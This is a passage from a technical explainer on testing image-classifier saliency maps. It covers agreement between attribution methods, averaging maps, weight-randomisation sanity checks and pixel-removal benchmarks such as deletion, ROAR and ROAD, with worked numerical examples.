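Another common strategy is to trust the regions that several methods highlight. Somani and Prasad call agreement a "stability proxy" and suggest that a region is likely to be meaningful if diverse methods highlight it. However, agreement is weaker evidence when the methods are not independent of each other.

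Agreement between two maps is stronger evidence when the methods' errors are independent. Suppose a region is as likely to matter to the model as not, and each method highlights 80 per cent of the regions that matter and 20 per cent of those that don't. If one map highlights the region, the odds that it matters are 4 to 1. If a second map also highlights it and the errors are independent, the odds rise to 16 to 1. If the second method always gives the same answer as the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1.

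Methods from one family are much closer to the second case. In *A Deep Learning Framework with Explainability*, Sluckin, Hekhuis and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict from MRI scans whether rectal cancer would return. On three test cases, the maps from Grad-CAM, XGradCAM (a variant that weights the gradients by the activations) and Eigen-CAM had structural similarities between 0.772 and 0.930. According to the paper's summary, the methods "consistently identified the same high-risk regions".

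Eigen-CAM ignores the target class, so it cannot identify a region as high-risk. If its map resembles a Grad-CAM map, that is probably because both mostly show where the layer is active. The network was also weak. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient whose cancer returned above one whose cancer did not, was 0.67 from the scans alone. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.40 to 0.95, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. Plain gradient maps and FullGrad, which combines gradients from the whole network, agreed with the others much less.

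Methods from different families can share errors too, if they share a setting. The detector for a black ball on a white background is a case where nearly everyone is wrong together:

| Method, with black as 0 | Score for each pixel of the ball |
|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0 |
| Occlusion, black fill | 0 |
| KernelSHAP, black fill | 0 |
| Size of the plain gradient | 1 |

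Two of the first four methods use gradients and the other two only run the model on altered images, but all four rely on the assumption that black means "absent". All four maps give the ball no importance, although the detector responds only to the ball. A majority vote would discard the only map that shows it.

Agreement may still help flag predictions that deserve a second look. Bitew and colleagues tested this on their malaria classifier, counting a method as supporting a prediction if its mask had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the box that annotators drew around the parasite. This measures localisation, so all three methods can support a prediction without their maps closely resembling each other. Accuracy was 73.8 per cent when no method supported the prediction, 81.0 with one, 84.4 with two and 89.5 with all three.

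The trend could have a simple cause, since a clear, well-centred parasite is easier both to classify and to highlight. Adding the number of supporting methods to the classifier's confidence improved the detection of wrong predictions only slightly, from an AUC of 0.812 to 0.836. The numbers may also be unreliable. The accuracy figures cover all 2,847 crops, including 1,708 on which the classifiers trained. A second analysis, on 60 held-out images, reports the same gap of 7.3 points between predictions with at least two supporting methods and the rest. Its confidence intervals for the two parasite species match those of the first analysis to the last decimal, which is very unlikely for samples of such different sizes.

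### Why correct maps can differ

Disagreement between saliency methods can be harmless, and *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) gives a general account of why. As Krishna and colleagues summarise it, the common methods all approximate the model near the image with a linear function, but they use different neighbourhoods and different measures of error. Each method picks the linear function g that minimises the average of a loss ℓ(f, g) over a set of altered inputs Z, where f is the model.

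LIME and KernelSHAP fit this description directly, with the partly hidden copies as Z. The gradient methods match the classifier's slopes instead of its outputs. The mean of a set of slopes is the single slope with the smallest average squared distance from them, so fitting over noisy copies of the image gives SmoothGrad, and fitting over tiny changes to the image gives the plain gradient. For Integrated Gradients, Z is the path from the baseline to the image.

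The model f(x) = x² at x = 1 is enough to show the consequence. The gradient is 2, while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives 1. Each predicts one kind of change well and the other badly:

| Change to the input | Actual change in output | Predicted with slope 2 | Predicted with slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise x from 1 to 1.1 | +0.21 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Remove x (from 1 to 0) | −1 | −2 | −1 |

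No straight line through the point (1, 1) fits both rows well, because the model is curved. In general, a linear function that fits a curved model well in one neighbourhood can fit badly in another. Han and colleagues call this a "no free lunch" result, and they advise deciding which neighbourhood matters and choosing the method that approximates the model best there.

The tabular results of Krishna and colleagues fit this account. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, as did Input×Gradient with Integrated Gradients, but measures of sensitivity disagreed with measures of contribution.

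The account assumes that a map is meant to stand in for the model as a linear function, and that the user can say which altered inputs matter. The second assumption is hard to meet for photographs, because few people who ask why a network labelled a photograph "boat" have in mind a distribution of half-grey versions of it. The account also does not cover Grad-CAM. It does not justify differences caused by sampling noise or software errors either, so it should not be used to defend every disagreement between maps.

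### What the scores cannot settle

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what even a perfectly computed map can reveal. The main results apply to methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, such as Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values. Linearity means roughly that if a model is a sum of parts, its scores are the sums of the parts' scores. The theorems also assume that the set of possible models is rich enough for a model's behaviour near the input to vary independently of its behaviour elsewhere, and neural networks meet this condition.

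Under these assumptions, someone who sees only the scores may do no better than guessing at questions such as whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output. For example, the one-input models f(x) = x and h(x) = 4x − 3x² both output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so any complete method must give x a score of 1 in both. But increasing x to 1.1 raises the output of f to 1.1 and lowers the output of h to 0.77.

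Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree perfectly on both models here, but their agreement does not help predict the direction of the change. The plain gradient, which is not complete, does give the direction, with a slope of 1 for f and −2 for h.

Sarpong and Commey say the result shows that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which makes disagreement unavoidable. The theorems are narrower than that, because they are worst-case results about what can be inferred from the scores alone when many different models could have produced them. They don't imply that every map is useless or that two complete methods must disagree. When the model is available, the practical answer is to define the question precisely and run the model on inputs with the relevant changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they edited the copyright tag out of a horse photograph.

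### Averaging the maps

Averaging several maps avoids having to choose between them and reduces errors that differ from map to map. If m maps have errors of equal variance σ² and pairwise correlation c, the error variance of their average is σ² × (c + (1 − c)/m). With independent errors, averaging five maps reduces the variance to a fifth. With c = 0.5, it reduces the variance only to 0.6 of its original value, and no number of maps can bring it below half. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the maps share, such as treating black as absent.

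Somani and Prasad found that a plain average of maps from different methods tends to be blurry. They use a weighted average that favors maps that are concentrated and that overlap the combined map. On PASCAL VOC, the result had an IoU of 0.78 with the marked objects, against 0.71 for the best single method, Grad-CAM++. The weighted average also scored higher on bird photographs (0.77 against 0.72), but much lower on underwater photographs (0.55 against 0.74).

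These figures measure localisation, which was the right goal for Somani and Prasad because they wanted to outline objects. The figures don't show that the combined map is more faithful to the classifier. The method also gives more weight to maps that overlap the others, so it works like the majority vote. In the black ball example, this would push the weight of the one useful map towards zero.

The more basic objection is that an average of different quantities may not measure anything. In the investment example, rescaling each pair of scores to add up to 1, as one would do with heatmaps before averaging them, gives this:

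| | First investment | Second investment |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Contribution | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The average makes the two investments look equally important. Both original answers were correct, but the average is wrong about where the next dollar should go and where the $115,000 came from. It also looks more moderate than either answer, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

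Elangovan and Ting object to combined scores for a similar reason. If a network's explanations look stable under one method and unstable under another, a composite score hides the conflict without settling which result should count. They also mention PEAR, which increases agreement between explanations by training the model to produce it. Because agreement is then a training goal, it is hardly independent evidence that the maps are right.

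Averaging makes sense when the maps estimate the same quantity, for example repeated LIME runs with different random seeds, or Integrated Gradients over a set of baselines chosen in advance. Maps of different quantities are more useful side by side, each labeled with what it measures. If they all highlight the boat's hull, then the hull is important under several definitions for this image, but finding out whether the network depends on it requires tests on the model.

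## Testing whether a map depends on the model: randomisation checks

One can test whether a heatmap reflects what a network has learned by making the map again for the same image with an untrained network. If the two maps are the same, they carry no information about what training changed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two checks based on this idea, and Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed them.

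### Random weights and shuffled labels

Weight randomisation replaces the learned weights with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues started at the output layer and worked towards the input, making a new map of the same image at each step, until no learned weights were left. They also randomised each layer on its own, keeping the learned weights in the others. They tested Inception v3, trained on ImageNet and randomised in 17 blocks, and small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

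Label randomisation removes the relationship between the training images and their labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of the digit and clothing datasets, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained new networks until they had memorised over 95 per cent of the labels. On test images, these networks did no better than guessing, so their maps should differ from those of networks trained on the true labels.

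The study measured the similarity between maps using SSIM, edge directions, and Spearman correlation of both signed and absolute values. As a baseline for no similarity, it also compared gradient-based maps of 50 photographs with pure noise. All four measures were within 0.005 of zero.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
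| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed and became more disconnected |
| Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible | Signs changed, but the digit stayed visible |
| Guided Backpropagation | Hardly changed | Changed, but still covered most of the digit |

Guided Grad-CAM, which takes its fine detail from Guided Backpropagation, also hardly changed when the weights were randomised. Another test used an Inception v4 network trained to predict a child's age from a bone X-ray. Its Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of the same network with completely random weights, so the map could not show which bones the trained network relied on.

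Grad-CAM's pass is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores stayed among the highest, along with those of the two guided methods. This may be because SSIM gives two blank patches a perfect score of 1, and a Grad-CAM map can be blank over much of the image after step 5 removes the negative values.

### Why an untrained network can outline an object

Adebayo and colleagues explain the outlines with a very small network that slides one filter over the image, applies a ReLU, and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the neighbouring ReLUs are on. In an even area, they are usually all on or all off, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, the pattern can change, which changes the gradient.

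A row of eight pixels with one edge is enough to see this. The filters below have opposite weights, and neither has learned anything. (The row continues with the same values at both ends.)

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient, filter (2, −3, 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient, filter (−2, 3, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 3 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

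The filter (2, −3, 2) leaves only the ReLU centred on pixel 5 off, while (−2, 3, −2) leaves only that one on, so the edge stands out in both maps. A filter with only positive weights would keep every ReLU on and give a flat map, but a real network has many filters.

Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar happens in deep networks. The plain gradient passed their check there, probably because random weights in many layers scramble it. Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals at every ReLU, so less cancels out. Earlier theoretical work they cite found that the method partly reconstructs the input image. When they blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges, the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much the same.

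Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients keep the object visible after randomisation because they multiply by the image. Suppose a white digit covers a fifth of a black image, with black encoded as 0, and we multiply the image by two unrelated sets of random gradients. The absolute values of the two resulting maps have a Spearman correlation of about 0.98, because the background is zero in both. If we keep the signs, the correlation is about 0. Similarly, Adebayo and colleagues found that on real networks the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Whether Integrated Gradients passes the check therefore depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs.

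Edges also attract human attention, so edge-like maps tend to look right to people, as Leavitt and Morcos point out.

### When the right answer is the same for both networks

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the task itself can make two maps alike. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network should rely on the digit, and a random network may respond to it too. Even a perfect method could then give similar maps for both networks. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem because they often show one centred object.

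They therefore designed tasks in which the trained network has to ignore something that a random network would respond to:

- In half of the MNIST images, they deleted the bottom half of the digit, and the network had to tell whole digits from halved ones.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both reached 99 per cent accuracy.
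- They put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the one from a fixed group of five classes determined the label. A ResNet-18 reached about 77 per cent.

On all three tasks, Guided Backpropagation gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks. In the espresso example, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the maps from a random network and a network not trained on this task highlighted both photographs.

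The evidence consists of example images judged by eye, but it is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the model. Refuting that claim does not make the method's maps of ordinary photographs more useful. If a random network gives the same map as the trained network, the map may locate the object correctly, but it provides no evidence that the trained network uses the object.

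Yona and Greenfeld also found that the plain gradient passed on their tasks, so the check gave no reason to prefer either method. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) randomised all the weights of a simple network trained on synthetic images, and every method it compared passed.

### Why a bigger change is not a better score

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) argue against ranking methods by how much their maps change when the model's weights are randomised, partly because the ranking conflicts with another test. On three CNNs, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse under weight randomisation than the plain gradient, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients. But when they blurred the regions that each map ranked highest, Guided Backpropagation and LRP did substantially better than the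 other three.

Noise is one cause of the conflict. Binder and colleagues prove that unrelated noise gives the lowest expected SSIM if two maps' patches cannot be negatively related on average. A method that returned pure noise would therefore get an almost perfect score. Rank correlation has the same weakness. Suppose a map consists of an edge filter's output plus noise that changes with the weights and has nine times the variance. The maps before and after randomisation correlate at only 0.1, even though the only stable part of the map does not depend on the model. Plain gradients are noisy in roughly this way, so part of their good score may come from noise.

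The other cause is that randomising from the output down leaves much of the network intact for most of the test. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the lake matter, so a faithful map should leave it out both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Strongly active regions also tend to stay influential. For example, suppose one group of activations is ten times as strong as another of equal size, and both get random weights. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's exceeds it only about 3 per cent of the time, according to the paper's formula.

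Skip connections, which carry activations around a layer unchanged, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits for the 1,000 classes still correlated with their original values. The LRP map also barely changed, which was correct because the network had barely changed.

This defence covers partly randomised networks, but it does not explain why Guided Backpropagation gave nearly the same map after Adebayo and colleagues replaced every weight. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the model should change the explanation. They advise using the check only to decide whether randomisation affects the map, not to rank the methods that pass.

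### Revised checks

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test. They randomise from the input upwards, or all layers at once, so that no learned features remain in the lower layers. They also propose two new scores.

Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) averages each method's maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them. In the edge-filter example, if the noise is independent from copy to copy, averaging raises the correlation from 0.1 to about 0.85 and reveals the part of the map that does not depend on the model. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the SSIM of the plain gradient and SmoothGrad rose strongly, while that of Guided Backpropagation and one version of LRP barely changed. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.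 The noise that this averaging can remove therefore seems to account for only a small part of the gap.

Efficient MPRT does not compare the two maps directly. It sorts each map's pixel scores into bins and computes the entropy, ξ = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of pixels in a bin. The result is the relative increase after full randomisation:

(ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

A positive value means the scores became more varied, which Hedström and colleagues expect when a network's output becomes less certain. They tested ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was consistently best, and none reached the entropy of a random map.

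Entropy ignores where the scores are in the map. A four-pixel map with scores 0, 0, 0, 1 has an entropy of 0.56. If randomising the weights changes the map to 1, 0, 0, 0, the highlight has moved, but Efficient MPRT gives 0, the same result as for no change. If the map becomes 0, 1, 2, 3 instead, the brightest pixel stays where it was, but the result is 1.47. Efficient MPRT can therefore supplement a direct comparison of the maps but shouldn't replace it.

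### What passing and failing mean

If a map stays the same when the model's weights are randomised, it cannot be explaining what the model learned, because a model that learned nothing gives the same map. If the map changes, it depends on the weights but may still be wrong. For example, flipping every map from a perfectly faithful method left to right would misplace the evidence in nearly every photograph, but the rank correlation between the trained and random networks' maps would not change.

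Eigen-CAM ignores the target class, but it would probably also pass a full randomisation check, because randomising the model's weights would change the activations it summarises. Chapagai and colleagues' Grad-CAM maps of chest X-rays passed a randomisation check but did not reveal the classifier's errors.

Researchers still sometimes take a pass as enough reason to trust a method. Lu, Aslani and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning-Based Long Term Mortality Prediction in the National Lung Screening Trial*, used the plain gradient and Grad-CAM to explain a 3D network for CT scans, and cited the 2018 results as their reason. Those results came from different networks and ruled out only one kind of failure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the layers of its own transformer and found little similarity between the maps before and after, though Pearson correlation was higher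 than rank correlation. It concluded that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", which low similarity cannot establish.

### Running the check on one's own model

The check takes little time for most methods, and it is worth repeating for each new combination of model and method.

1. Choose a few dozen images and keep the target class of each fixed. A randomised network will usually predict some other class, and switching to that class would change two things at once.
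2. Save the signed maps before taking absolute values or rescaling. For Grad-CAM, use the values from before step 5.
3. If the method uses random samples, run it twice on the trained network. A drop in similarity counts only if it goes clearly below the similarity between these two runs.
4. Randomise all the weights, including biases and normalisation parameters, and repeat with several seeds. Make sure that the random network's output still varies between images, because a network whose ReLUs are all off gives blank maps, which would look like a pass.
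5. Compare the maps by Spearman correlation, once with signs and once on absolute values. For SSIM, divide each map by the root mean square of its values, as Binder and colleagues do. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum lets a single extreme pixel change the whole map.
6. Run an edge filter, such as the Sobel filter, on each image. Compare its output with the absolute values of both the trained and the random network's maps.
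7. For a chance level, compare the trained network's map of each photograph with the random network's map of a different one.

| Similarity after randomisation | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| High with and without signs | The map is no evidence of what the model learned |
| Near chance with signs, high on absolute values | The signs depend on the weights, but the visible shape comes largely from the image or the architecture |
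| Near chance on both | The map depends on the weights, or is mostly noise |

Averaging the maps over about 50 noisy copies of the image and comparing them again can separate the two possibilities in the last row. A trained network may well rely on edges, so its map can resemble the edge filter's output without the method having failed. The resemblance is a warning sign when the random network's map matches the filter's output just as closely.

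Shuffling the labels requires a full training run, so it is practical mainly for small networks. Unlike a network with random weights, the retrained network has learned features of its own, so this test can show whether the maps depend on the link between the images and their correct labels. If the retrained network's maps still look like the original ones, they do not depend on that link.

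## Testing a map by removing pixels

If the pixels a map ranks highest matter to the model, removing them should lower the class score faster than removing others. A faithful map flipped left to right should do badly on this test, even though it would pass a randomisation check. The tester has to fill the removed pixels with something, and the choice of fill can determine which map scores best.

### Deletion and insertion

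Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned this idea into a general test for colour images. They found that LRP, which several of them had helped to develop, did better than plain gradients and an older method called deconvolution. Petsiuk and colleagues later proposed two versions, deletion and insertion, which are now in wide use. Deletion works like this:

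1. Fix the target class and rank the pixels from most to least important according to the map, breaking ties at random.
2. Choose a fill, such as grey, and a step size, such as 1 per cent of the pixels.
3. Record the class probability for the intact image.
4. Replace the next batch of pixels with the fill, run the model and record the probability again. Continue until no original pixels remain.
5. Compute the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels removed. For n equal steps, the area is (1/n) × (p₀/2 + p₁ + … + pₙ₋₁ + pₙ/2).
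6. Repeat the test on the same image with several random rankings.

A small deletion area is good because it means the probability fell early. Insertion starts from the filled image and restores the most important pixels first, so a large area is good. Each area needs to be compared with those from the random rankings, because a prediction that starts at 0.5 will usually give a smaller deletion area than one that starts at 0.99, whatever the map.

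Some studies run the test on only a fraction of the pixels. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions tests that cover 3.6, 30 or 50 per cent of them. The area under such a partial curve is not comparable with the area under a full curve.

### Two fills, two winners

Suppose two maps of the same boat photograph, and a random ranking, give these probabilities for "boat" in a deletion test:

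| Fill | Ranking | 0% removed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | Map A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Grey | Map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Grey | Random | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Blur | Map A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Blur | Map B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Blur | Random | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.59 |

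For the same model, photograph and maps, A does better than B when grey replaces the removed pixels, and B does worse than random. If the pixels are blurred instead, B does better than A and both maps beat random.

This could happen if A's top pixels are scattered over the boat and B's form one block on the hull. Greying out scattered pixels produces a speckled picture unlike anything in the training data, and the probability may collapse for that reason alone. Blurring the same pixels changes the picture much less. Greying out B's block leaves the outline of a hull, which the network may recognise, while blurring the block also softens its outline.

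Petsiuk and colleagues replace deleted pixels with a constant value. They argue that a good classifier can guess the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings, so blurring it hardly lowers the score. For insertion, they start from a blurred image, which avoids sharp edges around the restored pieces and raised the scores of all methods. These reasons are sensible, but a fill that lowers the probability quickly is not necessarily better, since it may do so for any ranking of the pixels.

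The test fails completely for the black ball on a white background when removed pixels are filled with black. The ball detector's output stays at 3 no matter which pixels are removed, so the useful map scores no better than the blank ones. With white fill, removing the ball's three pixels lowers the output to 0.

### Sharp maps and broad maps

Deletion and insertion can also rank maps differently. According to *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), the first few steps largely determine both scores. In deletion, those steps change a nearly complete photograph, and in insertion they add to a nearly empty one. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion, because a spread-out map restores useful context along with the object. It describes deletion as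 preferable because the images stay closer to the original, though the method it introduces also scores best on deletion.

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports these average scores on ImageNet:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.50 | 0.044 |
| XRAI, which scores whole regions | 0.40 | 0.086 |
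| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.033 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.051 |
| LRP-ε | 0.28 | 0.014 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.27 | 0.029 |

RISE has the best insertion score, and LRP-ε has the best deletion score. LRP-ε's deletion area of 0.014 means the network's output collapsed almost as soon as the first black pixels appeared. LRP-ε may have found the decisive pixels, or a few scattered black pixels may be enough to disrupt the network's output.

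Comparing with a random ranking helps to tell these apart, and some established methods fail to beat it. In *Look at the Variance!*, which used 2,000 ImageNet images, occlusion had a lower insertion score than random in three of four comparisons. In one of those three, occlusion scored 0.154, random scored 0.233 and RISE scored 0.546.

### When the method and the test use the same fill

A method that removes pixels to make its map has an advantage if the test removes them in the same way. Suppose occlusion replaces one pixel at a time with grey and ranks the pixels by how far the score falls. In a deletion test that also uses grey and removes one pixel per step, no other ranking can produce a larger first drop. The advantage is not guaranteed at later steps, because the effect of removing a pixel can depend on which others have already been removed.

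LIME and RISE may benefit in a similar but looser way. RISE dims pixels towards zero, and Petsiuk and colleagues' deletion test sets them to a constant. Their insertion test starts from a blurred image, so a shared fill is less likely to explain RISE's good scores there. A comparison is fairer if it uses a fill that none of the methods used, or reports results for several fills separately.

### How reliable is the score for one image?

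In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) examined the tests instead of the maps. They used a CNN with 86 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. They compared plain gradients, Input×Gradient, DeepSHAP and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP). As controls, they used an edge filter and 100 random orderings per image.

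Their main measure was the average drop in probability over L removal steps, which they took up to 100 pixels:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ [f(x) − f(x after k steps)], averaged over the images

When the most important pixels were removed first, Input×Gradient ranked highest with the mean colour as fill, and DeepSHAP ranked highest with random colours. When the least important pixels were removed first, where a small drop is good, the ranking was roughly reversed. The edge filter was now among the best, although it does not use the model. It ranks flat areas lowest, and replacing a flat area with the mean colour destroys little information.

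They also used Krippendorff's α to check whether the test ranked the methods consistently across images. It equals 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance agreement, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, when removed pixels were filled with the mean colour and the edge filter was one of the methods ranked. It fell to 0.37 without the edge filter, and to 0.22 with the edge filter but random colours in place of the mean. A method that scores best on average over 10,000 images may therefore score worse than others on a particular image.

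Tomsett and colleagues tested only one small network and warn that the numbers may not hold for other networks. Their results still show that a removal score needs checking before anyone uses it to choose a map.

### ROAR: removing pixels and retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) try to solve the fill problem by training a network on the filled images. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), makes a map for every training and test image and replaces the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels with the mean colour. It then trains a network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test set. Lower accuracy is supposed to indicate a better map.

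The ROAR experiments used ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on datasets of food and bird photographs, with five networks trained for each setting. When 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet images were removed at random, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent, but retrained networks reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the original network's failure therefore came from being tested on altered images unlike those it was trained on, not from a lack of usable information.

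After retraining, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than randomly chosen pixels, and usually did worse. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help either. VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging them did far better than random. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) used a wider set of measures, which often conflicted with each other, and found no substantial gain in faithfulness from SmoothGrad or VarGrad.

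Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the maps explain, which is a more basic limitation. Suppose a classifier recognises horses only by a copyright tag, and a map correctly highlights the tag. Once ROAR removes the tag from every image, the new network can learn to recognise the horse instead. Accuracy then barely falls, so the correct map gets a poor score. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that ROAR reveals more about which features matter in the dataset than about a particular model.

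Hooker and colleagues expect to detect such redundancy by removing more pixels until accuracy drops sharply. ROAR worked as intended on an artificial dataset in which only four of the 16 features carried information. When the model was retrained, accuracy stayed level under the worst possible ranking until 75 per cent of the features were gone. Accuracy fell much earlier without retraining, which made the ranking look informative. This supports ROAR as a test of which features predict the label, but the objection about the copyright tag remains.

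### ROAD: hiding where the pixels were

Retraining creates a second problem, because the new network can learn from the shape of the removed regions. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, and a perfect map marks exactly the object's pixels. Removing them leaves a grey patch on the same side, and the retrained network can use that patch to classify every image correctly. Accuracy doesn't drop, so ROAR gives the perfect map the worst possible score.

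Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much the masks alone reveal about the class. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, which are black-and-white images showing which pixels a method would remove. With masks from one version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, against 85 per cent for a network that saw the full images. This leak may partly explain why gradient maps did worse than random pixels in ROAR, since random masks contain no information about the class.

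They separate the leak from the remaining evidence with an identity. Here C is the class, M the mask and x′ the filled image, and I(a; b) is the information, in bits, that a and b share:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels add once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information the mask provides alone. The third is the information the mask would add once the filled image is known. In the left-or-right example with grey fill, the three terms are 0, 1 and 0, so the filled image still reveals the full bit. If the fill hid the mask perfectly, the terms would be 0, 1 and 1, and the filled image would reveal nothing.

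Rong and colleagues' test, ROAD (remove and debias), therefore uses a fill that is hard to spot. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

x(i, j) = 1/6 × (sum of the four direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours)

When missing pixels are adjacent, ROAD solves their equations together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot detect the filled-in pixels by their smoothness.

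Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods by removing the most important pixels first and again by removing the least important first, then correlated the rankings. They also checked whether retraining the classifier changed the rankings.

| Rankings compared on CIFAR-10 | Fixed fill | Neighbour fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
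| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Since retraining made so little difference with the new fill, ROAD leaves it out. Testing one method then took 33 seconds instead of 3,903. ROAD also avoids the objection that ROAR tests a different network.

The higher correlations show that ROAD is more consistent, but its rankings could still be wrong because both removal orders use the same fill. For example, removing only the black ball's centre pixel changes nothing, because the pixel is filled from its black neighbours. Removing all three of the ball's pixels fills them from the white ends of the row, and the detector's output falls to 0. Rong and colleagues also point out that some inconsistencies remain, and that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because a method could be good at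 finding irrelevant pixels and poor at ranking the relevant ones.

Another response is to combine the two removal orders in one score. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026), in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, compare the model's performance after removing the lowest k per cent of features with its performance after removing all the others:

EPC(k) = k/100 × [P(lowest k% removed) − P(top (100 − k)% removed)] / P(original)

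If accuracy is 0.8 on the original images, 0.6 without the lowest-ranked 75 per cent of pixels and 0.2 without the top 25 per cent, the score is 0.75 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.375. The tester still has to choose how to fill the removed pixels, and the paper reports that blur reduces artefacts on ImageNet. Integrated Gradients was the strongest method overall, although it did poorly in ROAR. The paper also shows that maps with higher scores tend to match regions people marked. This is evidence of localisation, but the relationship would not hold for a classifier that recognises boats by the water.

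### Smooth maps score better

Neither ROAR nor ROAD solves a problem with the shape of the removed area. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, a paper they revised for a 2026 workshop, removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle from bird photographs. After retraining, the networks had these accuracies:

| Removed at random | 10% of the image | 50% | 90% |
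|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 76% | 71% | 62% |
| One rectangle | 66% | 28% | 5% |

A rectangle of removed pixels can cover the whole bird, whereas scattered holes leave enough pixels to recognise it. The rectangle therefore looks like a far better explanation, even though neither choice of pixels depends on the model.

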